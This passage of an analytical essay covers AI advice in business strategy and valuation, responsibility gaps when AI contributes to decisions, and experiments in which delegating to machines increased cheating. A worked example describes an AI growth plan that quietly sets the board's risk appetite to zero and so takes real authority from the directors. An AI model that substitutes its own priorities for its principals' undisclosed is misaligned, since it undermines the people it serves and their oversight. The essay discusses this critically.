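Rankings that combined many answers, across several models, prompts and assumed roles, had a correlation of about 0.67 with human experts' rankings. A director who consults an AI about two acquisitions should therefore at least ask several times and swap the order of the two options. But agreement with experts is a poor measure of accuracy if the experts cannot predict success either.

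### Newer models and real outcomes

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* did compare predictions with real outcomes, in a venture tournament where no human-model pairing beat the best model. In autumn 2025, language models, 346 managers and three investors with MBA training read the same short summaries of 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, and predicted which would raise the most.

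| | Correlation with the true ranking | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money captured by its own top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% | More than 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers' pooled ranking | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Chance | 0 | 50% | 19% |

The managers' pooled ranking was barely better than chance overall, but its top picks raised about as much money as those of the best models. The projects raised between $10 and about $482,000, so someone choosing five of them needed to find the few large successes and could safely misjudge the rest. A board choosing acquisitions may be in a similar position, in which case an AI's overall accuracy would be a misleading measure of its usefulness.

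Combining Gemini's ranking with the best investor's reduced the correlation from 0.74 to 0.67. With only 30 projects, though, the gap between Gemini and the best investor could be due to chance (p = 0.063). Kickstarter campaigns also produce a result within weeks, and that result depends on outside backers. According to the paper, the outcome of an acquisition depends partly on how well the buyer integrates the business, and directors may know things about this that no summary contains.

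Simulations let researchers replay a long-term decision many times. Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, tested 34 language models in a business-school exercise with irreversible decisions and delayed feedback, where players balance current profits against investment in new technology. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* cites the study as evidence that models outperform people when the payoffs are well defined. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) cites it, along with another benchmark, as evidence that models write coherent strategies but struggle to respond to competitors and find a distinctive position. Both findings may be true, since a simulation rewards good play under fixed rules, while real competitors can change the rules.

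### AI advice to Kenyan entrepreneurs

The best evidence on actual profits comes from much smaller businesses. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs who ran businesses such as poultry farms and fast-food shops. A randomly chosen half could consult a GPT-4 assistant over WhatsApp, while the others received business guides, which almost nobody used. The researchers then tracked revenues and profits for two months.

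*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* found that an AI assistant had no detectable average effect on entrepreneurs' performance. In the published version, entrepreneurs who had been doing poorly before the experiment did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. The average entrepreneur received nearly two dozen suggestions, and the groups differed in which ones they carried out. The weaker performers were especially likely to cut prices and spend on advertising, generic advice that loses money in the wrong business. The stronger performers found changes that suited their own businesses, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash.

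This looks like the reverse of Csaszar and colleagues' result, in which AI improved the weakest plans and made no difference to the better ones. But the investors in that study only rated plans, while the Kenyan owners had to choose among suggestions and bear the consequences. An AI can make a weak plan more attractive to readers and still give advice that harms a weak business. No owner could have discovered this harm from her own accounts, because it appeared only in comparison with the control group, and a board has no control group either.

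More analysis does not necessarily help people choose. *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* reports an experiment in which 348 people evaluated startups. Using a language model changed how they thought about the problem but did not significantly improve their predictions. A summary by the Academy of Management's Technology and Innovation Management division adds that those who used the model considered more factors, but felt more overloaded and less that the judgement was their own.

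### Judgements of fact and judgements of purpose

All these experiments concern judgements of fact, such as whether demand will grow or which venture will raise more money. The answers eventually become known, though this may take years. A strategic plan also contains judgements of purpose, about how much risk the company should take and for whose benefit, and waiting does not settle these.

Judgements of purpose arguably belong to people however accurate AI becomes. A risk appetite is not a prediction that can be checked against what happens, so no forecasting record can qualify an AI, or an economist, to set one. Directors may set it because shareholders appointed them and can remove them, and forecasting better does not give anyone else that authority. *Can AI Do Strategy?* similarly leaves objectives, trade-offs, limits on risk and the final commitment to people. However, it is less certain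 that this will last, and says that decisions about risk rest with human judgement "at least for now".

AI can still help with questions of fact, such as how large a loss the company could survive and what the directors have preferred in the past. It might even predict the directors' next choice better than they could describe it, but they can reject that prediction, for instance because they regret the last gamble. Shareholders could also knowingly let an AI set the company's risk appetite. They would then have made a judgement of purpose themselves, provided they understood what they were handing over.

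### A plan with somebody else's risk appetite

Suppose a manufacturer's board asks an AI for a growth plan, and the AI compares two options (in millions):

| | Enter a new market | Expand at home |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | 60% chance of gaining 400 | 90% chance of gaining 100 |
| Bad outcome | 40% chance of losing 250 | 10% chance of losing 20 |
| Average gain | 140 | 88 |
| Standard deviation | 318 | 36 |

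A simple way to include risk appetite is to score each option as

score = average gain − k × standard deviation

where k is how much average gain the board would give up to avoid one unit of risk. The new market scores higher if k is below about 0.18, and expansion at home scores higher if k is above it. With k = 0.3, for instance, the scores are 44 for the new market and 77 for home.

The AI recommends the new market because it has the higher average gain, which amounts to setting k at zero. The directors approve the plan, which does not mention this. If asked, they would have set k at 0.3, because a loss of 250 million would force them to close a factory.

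If every probability in the plan is right, a reviewer who checks each figure will find no error, even though the board has chosen an option that it would have rejected by its own criteria. The result may not reveal the mistake either, because the entry succeeds 60% of the time. The case supports the argument, since better forecasting would not have helped.

An economist might object that zero is the correct value, because shareholders who own hundreds of companies can absorb one company's loss and should want its managers to pursue the highest average gain. This is right if the board should consider only those shareholders. But the factory's workers have only one job each, and the founder may have most of her wealth in the company. Whether the board should consider them too is itself a judgement about purpose.

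There is evidence that models have built-in priorities. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) tested GPT, Claude and two versions of Llama, one from before alignment and one from after. Alignment is the training that steers a model towards its maker's chosen values. In 20 scenarios with two options each, alignment made Llama much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified it. GPT and Claude were about as rigid as the aligned Llama, or more so. When the models ranked stakeholders by priority, alignment changed the order but did not make it neutral.

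Park also works out how far a model must depart from its usual behaviour to reverse a recommendation. If it picks an option with probability p under neutral wording, the minimum departure is

−½ ln(4p(1 − p))

This is 0.51 when p is 90% and 1.61 when p is 99%, so a strong default is much harder to shift than a moderate one. The formula does not give the amount of departure a particular model allows, so Park needed experiments to find it. His scenarios involved matters such as safety, honesty and autonomy, so his results are only indirect evidence about financial risk.

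Park borrows a distinction from economics between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and the initiative. The manufacturer's directors had formal authority, but the AI's ranking determined their choice. They could have kept real authority by agreeing, before they read the plan, on the largest loss they would accept, and by asking for the odds of each outcome as well as a recommendation. A 40% chance of losing 250 million would then have ruled out the new market, regardless of the AI's ranking.

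### Boards already buy plans from consultants

One objection is that boards have long let consultants supply their purposes. *Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) compares AI advice with the consultants whom the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington accuse of selling an "impression of value", and suggests that AI may be "an old problem in a new medium". If a board may adopt a consultant's plan along with the risk appetite hidden in it, it seems arbitrary to forbid the board from adopting an AI's plan in the same way.

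The simplest reply is that in either case the board should ask how much the plan could lose. A director who never asked this about the consultant's plan has made the same mistake as the manufacturer's board.

Another reply is that consultants are easier to challenge. The board can ask a partner at the firm why she favours the new market, and she has a reputation to lose. This reply is weaker than it seems, because an AI will also answer questions, though its answer may not reveal what produced the recommendation, and consultants have their own reasons to favour ambitious plans that need more consulting. A board can also replace its AI supplier, much as it can hire a different firm. But Park points out that suppliers do not disclose the priorities they build in, so the board may not know how the new system's priorities differ from the old one's.

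AI also has an advantage here, because a board can easily ask it for a plan for each of several risk appetites, or for a case against the plan the board prefers. When Csaszar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to attack a business school's strategy, it produced 15 counter-arguments. The objection therefore refutes the view that AI advice is uniquely dangerous, but it gives boards no reason to let any adviser, human or AI, choose their purposes for them.

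### Whether rivals would end up with the same plan

If many companies consult the same few models, they may also end up with similar strategies. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) asked seven leading models to choose between two options in each of seven strategic dilemmas, 50 times per model. Nearly all the models tended to choose a distinctive product over low costs, helping workers with technology over replacing them, and long-term over short-term performance. They differed substantially only on whether to explore new markets or exploit existing ones.

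The researchers then ran more than 15,000 trials with different prompts and more than 15,000 with different company descriptions, all on ChatGPT. Detailed context shifted the share of typical answers by only 11% on average. Changing the prompt had almost no effect on the first two preferences and moved the other five by 22%, mostly because the researchers reversed the order of the options. When the model did not have to choose, it often recommended doing both, which can leave a company with neither low costs nor a distinctive product.

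The researchers treat an even split as neutral, which is questionable because a good adviser with few facts might reasonably favour one side. The small effect of context is more worrying, because a company running out of cash needs different advice from one with large reserves. A standing preference for the long term is also partly a judgement about the company's purpose.

Models from the same family also make similar forecasts. In the Kickstarter tournament, the rankings by most GPT-5 variants correlated with one another at 0.80 to 0.97, while the human experts agreed much less. Some of this agreement is a good sign, since accurate forecasters should agree, but it can still hurt companies that rely on the forecasts. If five rivals' AIs all pick the same acquisition target, the bidding may push its price above the price assumed in any of their plans.

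However, similar wording does not prove similar strategy. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied code that people submitted to contests on Kaggle, a data-science website. The text of submissions to the same contest had become more alike, but he found no evidence that the approaches had converged. Contestants can see from their scores which approach works. A board planning a market entry has no such score, so business strategies might still converge. The Kenyan owners also made different changes after similar advice from one model, although the weaker performers leaned towards the same price cuts and advertising.

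None of these studies compared the strategies of real competitors before and after they adopted AI. There is fairly strong evidence that models give similar advice, but still little evidence that companies using them become alike. Whether they do depends largely on what each company adds to the AI's advice. Two manufacturers with identical forecasts from the same AI should still choose differently if one board sets k at 0.1 and the other at 0.3, but they will choose alike if both keep the AI's value of zero.

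## Whether a responsibility gap opens when AI contributes to a decision

The manufacturer's directors never chose the risk appetite behind their plan. If the new market fails and the factory closes, its workers will want to know whom to blame. The directors can say that every figure they approved was correct, and the AI's developer can say he had never heard of the company. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when it seems that someone should be blamed for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for blame. They have mostly been thinking of weapons and self-driving cars. In a bank or a fund, a person often has to approve the AI's work before it takes effect, which changes the argument considerably.

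### Control and knowledge

Most accounts of moral responsibility set two conditions for blaming a person for an outcome. She must have had control, in that she could have acted differently in a way that mattered to the outcome. She must also have had knowledge, in that she understood what she was doing and what might result. Ignorance excuses her only if she could not reasonably have known better. For example, a driver who hits a pedestrian while reading a message is not excused by having failed to see the pedestrian.

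Four people contributed to the purchase at 1,667 million, and they meet the conditions to different degrees:

| Person | Control | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst who approved the draft | Could have changed the 3% or refused to sign | Did not know that the filings supported only 2%, but could have found out with the filings and enough time |
| Fund manager who bought the company | Could have declined to buy | Saw an approved valuation, and had reason to doubt it only if he knew how little checking lay behind the approval |
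| Executive who bought the AI system | Had no say over this draft, but chose the tool and set the time for review | Could have known how often the tool made such errors, but not that it would make this one |
| Developer at the supplier | Influenced how the model handles missing evidence, but not the prompt or the purchase | Knew the model's general faults and nothing about this company |

If the analyst had only four minutes and no filings, she controlled her signature but could not have learned that 3% was too high. She could have refused to sign anything she had no time to check, so she may deserve some blame, though less if she would have lost her job for refusing. In that case the executive meets both conditions, because he set the time for review and could easily have found out that it was too short.

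The analyst would be to blame for approving this number, and the executive for running a process that lets unsupported numbers through, even though he never saw the draft. A responsibility gap opens only if all four people have a good excuse. The manufacturer's directors have no such excuse. They controlled the vote, and they could have learned the odds of losing 250 million by asking for them.

### Matthias's argument

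The case for gaps goes back to Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which concerns machines that learn while in use. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can justly blame someone for what a machine does only if that person had enough control over it, and control requires being able to predict its behaviour.
2. Neither the maker nor the user of a learning machine can predict or control everything it does.
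3. Some of the behaviour that nobody could predict or control causes harm.
4. Therefore, people cannot justly blame anyone for that harm.

Matthias supports the first premise with everyday objects. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle normally is responsible, because everyone knows what a candle does, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could expect that. A manufacturer passes control of a device to the user through the operating manual, from which the user learns how the device will behave.

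Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that changes its own behaviour. Matthias imagines a lift system that learns a building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had adjusted its own settings since installation, and could not have ruled out mistakes, because the system learns by trial and error. Programmers once wrote every line of a program and could correct any of them, but nobody can read off what a neural network has learned.

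The second premise is weaker for a valuation tool. A language model usually doesn't change between releases, so a fund can test the version it plans to use. The model is still somewhat unpredictable, since nobody can work out beforehand which growth rate it will use for a given company. But the analyst can read the rate in the draft and change it before the fund buys anything.

Matthias dismissed human checking in a footnote about a system that diagnoses lung cancer. He argued that nobody would need the machine if an expert could check every diagnosis. That may be true of a rural clinic without a pathologist. But a fund that already employs analysts buys the tool to save them drafting time, and it still gains if checking a draft takes less time than writing one.

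He makes a better point in his conclusion, that supervision can be impossible because the machine has more information than the person, works too fast, or would cost too much to supervise. Speed is an obstacle for the fund whose AI revalues 300 holdings overnight. Cost is different, because a fund that could afford a proper check but rushes its analyst has chosen to give up control, and people can blame whoever made that choice.

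Whether a responsibility gap opens depends largely on how strictly one reads the first premise. Makers can often predict a machine's errors statistically, but Matthias does not accept this as an answer. He says that knowing 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance does not guarantee against errors. In finance, however, people regularly blame each other based on statistics. A bank that lends to 1,000 businesses cannot predict which of them will default, but if its managers expected 30 defaults and set aside enough money for only ten, they are to blame for the shortfall.

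A person can therefore be to blame for accepting too high an error rate, even if nobody could have foreseen the particular error. When someone must approve a valuation, Matthias's argument still applies to a small class of cases where a reviewer with enough time and the right documents could not have found the error, and the firm had good reason to use the tool.

### Four gaps, only one of them about blame

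AI can also interfere with responsibility when nobody is trying to assign blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Mills cites their paper when he warns that accountability comes under pressure once people only approve or observe.

A culpability gap, the kind that concerned Matthias, opens when something has gone wrong and everyone involved has a good excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that the excuse may come from the number of people involved as well as from the machine's ability to learn. Suppose a bank values an office building with one supplier's model, another supplier's data and a template that its own staff wrote. Each party tested its own part and found it sound, but the template and the data define floor space differently,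 so the valuation is too high. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who expect to have an excuse will take less care, that victims will be less likely to receive compensation, and that public anger may fall on a scapegoat.

Moral accountability, in their sense, is the duty to explain one's reasons to other people, even if they have no power to punish. A charity might ask its portfolio manager why he sold its shares in a local employer. If he followed an AI ranking, he may only be able to say that the company ranked 180th out of 200. Even if the sale was profitable and nobody is to blame, the charity still has not been given a reason for it.

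Public accountability is the duty of public bodies to justify their conduct to a forum that can question and judge them. Mustacchi (2026), in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, gives the example of the European Central Bank, which uses machine learning to forecast inflation and has to explain its policies to citizens, mainly through the European Parliament. People still set interest rates, but AI can influence which risks they discuss. If the AI is opaque, the bank may struggle to explain how it reached an assessment, even though everyone knows who took the final decision. Mustacchi wants central banks to be able to reconstruct what the AI produced, who reviewed it, whether anyone questioned it and who took responsibility for using it.

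Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also warn that when a public agency automates its decisions, discretion passes from officials to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies and whom the public can rarely question.

Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to prevent harm and promote certain shared goals. People can fall short of it in two ways. Some do not realise they have the duty. A supplier's engineers may assume every fund checks the growth rates, while the fund's executives assume the supplier has already checked them. Others know their duty but lack the ability or the will to carry it out. An analyst may know she should open the filings but have a long queue and a manager who counts finished drafts.

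In the fourth gap, unlike the first, someone is often to blame. The fund's executives should have asked who was checking the growth rates, and it is no excuse that the question never occurred to them. The word "gap" may therefore be too broad. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

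### Tracking and tracing at 200 approvals a day

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubt that more transparent models or new liability rules would be enough to close all four gaps. They favour meaningful human control, an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. In the version they adopt, from a 2018 paper by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a system has to meet two conditions, and "system" includes the people and the organisation as well as the software:

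- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts.
- **Tracing:** for each relevant action, at least one person involved in designing, developing or using the system understands what it can and cannot do. The same person knows that others may rightly hold her to account for it, and is able to live up to that role.

A reviewer who approves 200 AI valuations in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, enough to check two figures at the pace of the crowdworkers in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

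One way to test for tracking is to change a fact that matters and see whether the result changes. If a company's filings supported growth of 2% instead of 3%, the fund would want to pay less for the company. The reviewer would probably approve 3% either way, unless growth was one of the two figures she always checked. If it was, the process would respond to evidence about growth but to little else. A rule that blocks growth rates above 2% that have no source would respond to the missing evidence every time.

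Software can therefore sometimes track the fund's reasons better than a rushed reviewer. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept this, allowing that a machine without human supervision may remain under meaningful control if its surroundings are simple enough, as with a self-driving car in its own lane. Conversely, the manufacturer's plan failed on tracking even though a full board voted on it, because the AI would have ranked the options the same way however much risk the directors were willing to take.

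The tracing condition depends on finding the right person. The reviewer is the obvious candidate because she signs off on the decisions, but she has too little time to do what the role requires. The executive who decided on 200 approvals a day could satisfy the condition instead, but only if he knows how often the tool makes mistakes and how little the reviewer can check, and accepts that he will answer for the errors that get through. If he thinks she checks everything, and she thinks the tool hardly ever makes a mistake, nobody satisfies the condition.

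The tracing condition is meant to prevent both scapegoating, where people blame someone who had no fair chance to avoid the harm, and impunity for avoidable harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The legal process focused on the operator on board, who could have intervened but did not. They argue that some blame also seems to belong to Uber, which was testing features on public roads that were not yet safe, and to the state authorities, who had allowed the tests in order to attract technology companies. By the same reasoning, a fund that blames only the reviewer for an error among her 200 valuations makes her a scapegoat.

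The theory does not specify how much control is enough. At 20 valuations a day, the reviewer would have 24 minutes for each, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is enough. Planted errors can help measure tracking, because a reviewer who corrects most of them has shown that her decisions respond to the facts, at least for errors of that kind. It is less clear how a firm would measure whether somebody understands the system and accepts responsibility for it.

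### A careful analyst and a lucky one

Philosophers have several replies to the gap argument, and two cases help to tell them apart.

In the first case, an AI forecasts a company's cash flow from its payment records. It leaves out 10 million a year in refunds and, through a separate mistake, 10 million in income from a contract that is about to end. The analyst compares last year's total with the audited accounts, and it matches because the two omissions cancel out. She traces a large sample of payments to bank records and finds them all correct, and a colleague repeats her checks with the same result. Suppose no other check a reasonable firm would make could have exposed the mistakes.

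The fund assumes a cash flow of 100 million and pays 100 / 0.07, or 1,429 million. The refunds continue after the contract ends, so the actual cash flow is 90 million and the company is worth 1,286 million. The fund overpays by 143 million.

In the second case, an analyst approves a draft without reading it. The draft correctly assumes growth of 2%, and the fund buys at a fair price. No one is harmed, so there is no responsibility gap, but the analyst did nothing to earn the good result.

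People often blame a careless person less when things turn out well, even though she had no influence over the outcome. Philosophers call this moral luck. It would be odd for the fund to judge the lucky analyst much more kindly than a colleague who signed a draft with 3% growth just as carelessly. The fund also has a practical reason to treat them alike, because the lucky analyst may well sign the next bad draft.

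### Blaming the decision to use the system, or the firm

Someone who cannot control a system may still have controlled the decision to use it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a car company's manager can be to blame for putting a vehicle on the road if he knew that nobody could sufficiently predict or explain its behaviour, even if he could not foresee the particular crash. Likewise, an executive is to blame if he gives analysts a forecasting tool that left out records in tests.

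This reply does not apply to the careful analyst's case if the executive tested the tool properly and it left nothing out. He knew the tool would make some mistakes, but analysts do too, so that alone did not make it wrong to use. Tracing the loss to an earlier decision identifies someone to blame only if that decision was bad. Blaming the lucky analyst for her conduct requires no such tracing, because she could have read the draft.

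Simpson and Müller, as discussed by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, accept that some accidents are nobody's fault. Bridges occasionally collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions, and society tolerates this. They would accept AI on similar terms if it reduces the total risk, minimises the risk to each person, and fails as rarely as is technologically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this leaves too much to the experts who decide what is feasible, and note that courts hearing medical negligence cases have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions of what was reasonable. In finance, the supplier and the fund's own specialists would probably set the acceptable error rate, while investors bore most of the loss.

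The firm as a whole could also be to blame. A fund has a board, written procedures and the power to change them, so it can be at fault even if no individual did anything seriously wrong. Suppose three of its teams had each noticed the tool leaving out a few records and treated this as a minor glitch. No team alone would have had enough evidence to stop using the tool, but their combined reports would have been enough. People could then blame the fund for having no system to collect those reports.

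The careful analyst's fund had sound procedures, so blaming it would be as unfair as blaming her. The lucky analyst's fund may be at fault if many of its analysts sign drafts without reading them, however well its purchases have turned out.

A paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute rejects group responsibility for AI on the ground that the people who develop a system are connected only by their involvement with a machine. This is a good objection to treating the supplier, the data company and the fund as one group, but a much weaker one to treating the fund alone as a group, since its members work under common rules towards a common purpose.

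### Answering for something without being at fault

*Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* asks whether people can take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by saying so, much as they take on an obligation by making a promise. Even if nobody is to blame for the forecasting tool's errors, the fund's chief investment officer might announce that she will answer for them. She would then owe investors an explanation and perhaps an apology for the 143 million. This would close the gap in accountability but not the gap in blame, because a person cannot make herself careless by declaration.

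In a different paper, *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that people can be answerable without volunteering to be. He starts from the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame the driver, but it would be callous of him to dismiss the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that the driver owes the child's parents an answer, even if he can only say that he did his best and failed. He holds more generally that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, whether or not she was at fault.

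He supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If someone promises to take his children to the beach and cannot, his reason for going remains as a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologising. When a person fails to prevent a harm she was obliged to guard against, the next best thing includes explaining herself to those harmed.

On this view, the careful analyst must answer for the overpayment. So must the fund manager, the executive and the developer, if each contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against such losses. Kiener therefore thinks AI produces an abundance of responsible people, and that the difficulty is dealing with so many of them.

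Kiener calls his argument an inference to the best explanation and admits that it is not a conclusive proof. Other philosophers hold that the lorry driver is not answerable, because the accident does not reflect his judgement. The argument may also be weaker for investors who have lost money than for parents who have lost a child, since it relies on how disrespectful it would be to refuse them an answer. Matthias was worried about blame as well as explanations, and the argument does not refute him, because the careful analyst can be answerable for the 143 million without anyone being to blame for it.

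Kiener's condition does not apply to the lucky analyst, because she caused no harm. Her manager can still ask why she signed a draft without reading it, but only because she had a duty to the fund to check it properly, whatever the outcome.

### Whether there is a gap, and whether it matters

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology opens a responsibility gap. He sees responsibility as a flexible practice that people can adapt to new technologies. The notes to his interview on the podcast Philosophical Disquisitions, *Is There A Techno-Responsibility Gap?*, describe three sides of responsibility: whether an action reflects someone's character, whether that person owes an explanation, and whether others may hold them to account.

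This helps with the case of the careful analyst. The overpayment does not show that she was careless, but she can explain what she checked, and the fund can require her to help correct the process. Something is still missing only if one insists that someone must be to blame. *Responsibility gaps and technology* traces the whole dispute to older disagreements of this kind, particularly over how much attitudes like resentment matter to responsibility.

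Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, doubts that anyone has shown when responsibility gaps occur, though he does not rule them out. He imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to reduce the risks. She cannot predict what it will do, but she is clearly to blame if it injures someone. People who believe in gaps must therefore either say that a machine's autonomy excuses even careless people, which is implausible, or say that gaps occur only when everyone was careful and specify what such a situation looks like.

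The careful analyst's case seems to be such a situation, but it may not satisfy Königs either. He counts something as a responsibility gap only if the system's autonomy is the reason nobody is responsible. A conventional program could have left out the same refunds and contract, so the loss may just be an accident involving unusual software. Somebody may also seem to deserve blame only until the details are known. An investor who hears that the fund overpaid by 143 million will suspect carelessness, but once he learns what the analyst checked, he may decide that nobody deserves blame.

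Even if responsibility gaps exist, Königs sees little reason to worry about their effect on behaviour. People can still blame and punish careless engineers and analysts, so they still have an incentive to be careful. Using AI does not excuse an analyst who was careless but lucky, and there is no behaviour to correct if the analyst was careful.

His argument works only if others can tell the two analysts apart, but their signatures look the same. If the lucky analyst's next draft is wrong, she can claim that she read it closely and that the error was undetectable. Unless the fund records what its analysts check, it may be unable to prove otherwise, and she would escape blame she deserves. This would weaken the incentive to be careful, as those who believe in responsibility gaps fear, although it is not strictly such a gap because she meets the conditions for blame.

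Champagne objects in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* that Königs's position makes no sense, because a gap in responsibility that troubles nobody would not be a gap. This is partly a dispute about words. Königs considered including a public demand for someone to blame in his definition, but left it optional. We can still ask, without using the word "gap", whether it is bad that nobody is to blame for the lost 143 million. The investors' loss is bad, but blaming someone who did nothing wrong would not make things better.

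Some responsibility gaps might even do good. Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that people sometimes face choices in which every option wrongs someone, and that machines can usefully relieve them of that burden. Suppose a development bank can rescue only one of two equally deserving companies, and the workers of the other will lose their jobs. An official who makes many such choices may suffer for years. If the bank lets an AI choose, the official may be spared some of the guilt, and it is not obvious that the workers are worse off.

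Danaher defends only some gaps, and his argument does not support the one in the careful analyst's case, because she had to get a fact right rather than make a tragic choice, and nothing good comes of the fund's loss. His argument does not excuse the lucky analyst either. A board could also abuse it by calling a choice tragic whenever it would rather not defend that choice. Choices between the interests of different people are judgements of purpose, and directors have good reasons to make those themselves. Perhaps a bank should at most use an AI, or a lottery, to pick between options that its officials have already judged equal, and have the officials answer for that judgement.

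### Responsibility that is shared, diluted or absent

When many people in a large organisation contribute to an outcome, it can be hard to say who is responsible, and sometimes nobody's contribution seems large enough to justify much blame. This "problem of many hands" long predates AI, and Königs treats it as separate from responsibility gaps because it also arises without autonomous machines. An AI-assisted valuation can involve both problems, and three kinds of case look alike from outside.

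Responsibility is shared when several people each meet the conditions for blame. If the analyst and the fund manager both notice that the 3% has no support and let it pass, either could have prevented the purchase, and neither can use the other's silence as an excuse. Kiener follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman in holding that each person's responsibility does not shrink as more people share it. The analyst can therefore be fully responsible without being solely responsible, even if ten colleagues also kept quiet.

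Responsibility is diluted when each person makes a small mistake and the mistakes add up. Suppose the correct figures are a cash flow of 100 million, a discount rate of 9% and growth of 2%. The data supplier's staff estimate the cash flow slightly too high, the author of the fund's prompt template sets the discount rate slightly too low, and the analyst accepts a growth rate that is slightly too high:

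| Mistake | Value (millions) | Excess over 1,429 (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Cash flow of 102 million | 1,457 | 29 |
| Discount rate of 8.8% | 1,471 | 42 |
| Growth rate of 2.2% | 1,471 | 42 |
| All three together | 1,545 | 117 |

Each mistake alone raises the value by 3% or less, which many reviewers would accept. Together they raise it by 8%. About 4 million of the 117 million excess comes from the combination rather than any single mistake. It would be harsh to blame any of the three people for the whole excess, but each is to blame for being a little too optimistic. Someone who saw all three figures together and could have worked out their combined effect may deserve more blame than any of them. On Kiener's view, even a tiny contribution makes a person answerable, though a larger one may give her a stronger duty to explain herself.

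Nobody is to blame for the loss in the careful analyst's case. Adding more people would not change this, because each of them would have the same good excuse. A firm can easily confuse this with dilution, since in both cases everyone can truthfully say they did nothing seriously wrong, but it should respond to the two differently. After the 117 million error, it could appoint one person to test how the assumptions work together and give her time to do it. After the 143 million error, it has nobody to reprimand, but it can add a check for missing records.

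AI increases the number of people and organisations involved in a decision, because the supplier, its data sources and the people who write the prompts all influence the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility is harder to assign the more complex a system is. But an AI-assisted process can also leave a better record than a committee that sets the discount rate in an unrecorded conversation. A fund can log each prompt, the sources the tool opened, and every change to a figure with the name of the person who made it. It could then check who lowered the discount rate and whether the analyst opened the filings. To judge whether she had a fair chance to use them, the fund would also need to record how many other drafts she had to approve that day.

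## How delegation to AI changes conduct and blame

Experiments can show how people behave when an AI acts for them and whom people blame afterwards, but whether anyone deserves blame for a bad AI-assisted decision is a matter for argument. Researchers have tested whether people who delegate to an AI act worse, whether they feel less responsible, and whether others blame them less. These effects are easy to confuse, but one can occur without the others. For example, a manager who inflates a valuation through an AI might feel guilty and still escape punishment.

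### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments on conduct. In the first two, participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned one US cent for every point they reported, so reporting a 6 paid six cents whatever the die had shown. In the first experiment, 597 people were randomly assigned either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways. In the second, with 801 people, those given a machine could choose whether to use it. About half did, and the results below cover only that half and the people who had no machine.

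| Who reported the rolls | Participants (first, second experiment) | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 152, 205 | 95% |
| A machine with rules: the participant stated what to report for each number on the die | 142, 104 | about 75% |
| A machine trained on examples: the participant chose a set of reports that were always accurate, sometimes inflated or always 6 | 150, 103 | about 50% |
| A machine with a goal: the participant set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 153, 99 | about 15% |

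Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's reluctance to see themselves as dishonest. Someone writing rules has to spell out the lie, for instance by telling the machine to report a 6 whenever the die shows a 2. Someone turning a dial towards profit only expresses a preference and leaves the machine to work out how to satisfy it. The same difference exists in a fund whose fees depend on the value of its unlisted holdings. A manager who types "use 3% growth, whatever the filings say" knows he is being dishonest. If he asks for "the highest value we can defend", he may get the same 3% but can tell himself that he never asked for it.

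The 15% figure somewhat exaggerates the difference. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so people turning it at random would have been counted as honest 14% of the time. However, the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead, and when they relabelled the dial. Even with explicit rules, honesty fell from 95% to 75%, which the researchers had not expected.

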